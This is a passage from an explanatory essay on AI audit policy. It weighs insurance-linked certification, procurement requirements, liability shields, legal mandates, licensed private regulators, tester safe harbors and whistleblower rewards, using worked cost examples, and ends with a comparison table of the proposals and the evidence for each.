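Linking certification to insurance could also discourage lenient certificates, because a certifier that shares in the losses pays for its own mistakes. How strongly depends on the share of each loss AIUC would bear. A certifier that earned most of its money from certificates and commissions would gain from approving more agents.

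No independent study appears to have measured whether agents with the certificate fail less often or cost insurers less. Most of the favourable accounts come from parties with a financial interest. AIUC sells the scheme, AICPA's members can earn fees from the examinations, and Desai, who calls the joint service promising, heads a firm that sells AI assurance. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 48-author paper that argues for a larger role for insurance, and Bak-Coleman notes that Dattani also sits on METR's board.

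Insurers could supply better evidence by publishing the number and cost of claims for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work. But careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so a lower claim rate among certified agents would not prove that certification caused it. A firmer test would be to offer free certification to a random half of applicants and compare the two groups' losses a year later.

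### Government as a customer

A government can require audits of the AI systems it buys, even without regulating AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend this especially for health and defence. The contract would state the assurance level, the risks covered and the kind of accreditation the auditor needs. The company would pay for the audit and recover the cost through the price, and the purchasing agency would receive the report.

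In the chat assistant example, $2 million of extra profit was enough to make the company buy the audit, and one contract with a large public hospital network could be worth that much. The success of SOC 2 reports among corporate customers offers some support for the idea. But many buyers only check that a supplier has the report and never read it, so suppliers have little reason to pay for a demanding auditor, and the same could happen with AI audits.

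An agency that urgently wants the best model may also waive the requirement, especially if only one developer offers what it needs. Procurement rules also do not affect developers that sell nothing to government. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat these rules as a compromise between a general mandate and doing nothing.

### Liability, and the danger of a cheap shield

Stricter liability raises *a*, the share of the harm that the company bears, and in the chat assistant example a small rise was enough to make the audit worthwhile. The company pays the people it harmed an amount set by the courts, and lawsuits can make internal documents public. Regulators don't have to understand the technology in advance. But victims have to know that an AI system harmed them and be able to prove it, which a rejected job applicant rarely can. Liability can also make the company more afraid of what an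 auditor might write down.

Some proposals offer companies protection from lawsuits if they undergo an audit. This removes the fear that an audit report will be used as evidence against them, and it may persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme. This protection can also leave the public worse off than if there were no audits.

Suppose the chat assistant has a fault that will cause $50 million of harm, of which the company expects to pay $5 million. The company knows about the fault and can repair it for $3 million. Under ordinary liability, it repairs the fault, because spending $3 million saves it $5 million. Now suppose a law shields any company that has passed an audit from liability, and a shallow audit that will miss the fault costs $500,000. The company buys the audit and skips the repair. This saves it $2.5 million compared with the repair, while its users suffer $50 million of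 harm and cannot recover any of it in court.

Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse for almost everyone. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a system in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. A safer law could also withhold protection from a company that knew of the fault or kept relevant evidence from the auditor. In the example, either rule would restore the company's reason to spend the $3 million, as long as victims could prove what the company knew.

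### Legal mandates

An audit mandate removes the advantage a company gains by skipping an audit that its rival pays for. It can also specify who sees the report and what must happen afterward, decisions that market pressure usually leaves to the company. The evidence from Europe and New York shows more about how to get reports written than about whether they make systems safer.

If a law mandates audits before the available auditors can carry them all out carefully, some auditors will cut corners. Brundage and colleagues propose public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits the field can handle and how good those audits are. One measure of quality would be how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Legislators could then raise the requirements as capacity grows, which would be more reliable than choosing a start date years ahead and hoping that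 enough auditors exist by then.

The law also has to define what counts as passing. Faveri and colleagues would let governments require an assessment without specifying its content, so that industry can choose suitable methods. This keeps the rules flexible, but it lets companies set their own standard, which also weakens the White House accord. It is also hard to decide which companies the law should cover. For example, a threshold based on the computing power used in a model's first stage of training can miss a model that gained its dangerous abilities later. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. This would spare some harmless companies that the threshold wrongly covers, but it would not catch a dangerous company below the threshold.

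### Private regulators with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators and require every AI company to buy the services of one. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to voters. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and the private regulator would write detailed rules to achieve it and inspect the company. The government would inspect the private regulator and could take away its licence.

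Competition should reward regulators that reach the government's target cheaply, but it could equally reward lenient ones. Suppose one regulator charges $2 million and requires $10 million of safety work, while another charges $1 million and requires $2 million. A company saves $9 million a year by choosing the second. The market is working as intended if the second regulator has found a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety, but if it has only lowered its standards, the government has to notice and act.

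The government can compare private regulators by their results if the outcome is common enough to measure. For example, it could send a few thousand questions to chat assistants under each regulator and compare how often they give dangerous advice. For a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years, it would have no results to compare and would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

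Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. US financial rules relied on government-recognised rating agencies, but recognition did not prevent inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis. Hadfield and Clark's proposal is stronger because the government would monitor outcomes and could revoke licences. But revoking the licence of a private regulator that oversees half the industry would be disruptive, so it would be hard for the government to threaten this credibly.

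Bova and colleagues built their simulation to study this proposal, so their vigilant payments are one possible safeguard, though a weaker one where there are few AI companies. A law could also require a company to explain any change of regulator, require each report to go directly to the government, and have the government repeat a random sample of inspections.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a voluntary version in which governments authorise "independent verification organisations". The original version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that Fathom supported, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems and revoke approval from those that performed badly. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. It combined the two dangers described above, because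 developers could have looked for a lenient certifier and gained legal protection if they found one. The attorney general's supervision would have been the main defence against both.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to use a licensed verifier. Because each developer would still choose its own verifier, verifiers would have to fear losing their licences more than losing repeat business.

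### Protecting testers, auditors and whistleblowers

Outsiders can find some faults without a contract, if the law and the company allow it. A safe harbor would protect people who test a system in good faith under published conditions. Brundage and colleagues want it to shield testers from account bans as well as lawsuits, and to require them to report their findings responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. A company can offer much of this protection immediately by writing it into its terms of service. Testers could then report directly to the company, and later to the public, without anyone hiring an auditor.

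Software security offers the closest precedent. Many companies publish rules for reporting security flaws, and since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. Researchers have done little to measure how much extra testing such policies produce. Registering testers in advance would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but a company that controls the register can turn away its critics.

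Commissioned auditors need protection too. An audit firm may have much less money than its client, and a lawsuit over lost sales or a fallen share price could ruin it. The firm might sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

Protecting auditors conflicts with punishing lenient ones, because complete immunity would remove much of the penalty P, which helps make honesty worthwhile in the auditor's decision condition. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. An auditor who reported an unwelcome finding with proper evidence would then be safe, but one who approved a system without testing it could still lose in court. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable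 for harm.

Employees often know what an auditor has missed, and rewards for whistleblowers would encourage them to come forward. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in American health care, where they can often claim a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards have some effect.

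This kind of reward comes out of a fine, and the White House accord doesn't include fines. Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation. Even 30% of that would be $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for an experienced engineer at a leading AI company, and an engineer who reported a violation might never work in the industry again. A levy-funded body could offer larger rewards if it checked claims carefully enough to deter false ones.

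### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Obstacle it removes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment with assigned auditors | Auditor's fear of losing the client | Strong for pollution audits, from one trial that also used backchecks; none for AI |
| Industry levy | Lack of money outside the company's control | Works for funding the US accounting overseer; no test for paying auditors |
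| Limits on consulting and client share | Dependence through other business | Common practice in finance; hard to apply to so few AI companies |
| Overseer of auditors | Low chance of exposing a lenient audit | Moderate, from financial auditing |
| Accreditation | Buyers' difficulty in recognising a competent auditor | Weak |
| Insurance priced on audits | Company's neglect of rare losses | Mostly theory; no independent results for AIUC-1 |
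| Public procurement | Lack of commercial benefit from an audit | Indirect, from SOC 2 |
| Stricter liability | Company bears too little of the harm | Mostly theory |
| Liability shield for audited companies | Fear of what an audit may reveal | Theory; likely to do harm if audits are shallow |
| Legal mandate | Rivals' gain from skipping audits | Moderate for producing reports; weak for safety |
| Licensed private regulators | Government's lack of expertise | One simulation; discouraging record of credit ratings |
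| Safe harbors | Testers' and auditors' fear of bans and lawsuits | Practice in software security; few measurements |
| Whistleblower rewards | Evidence that only employees have | Moderate for corporate fraud; none for AI |
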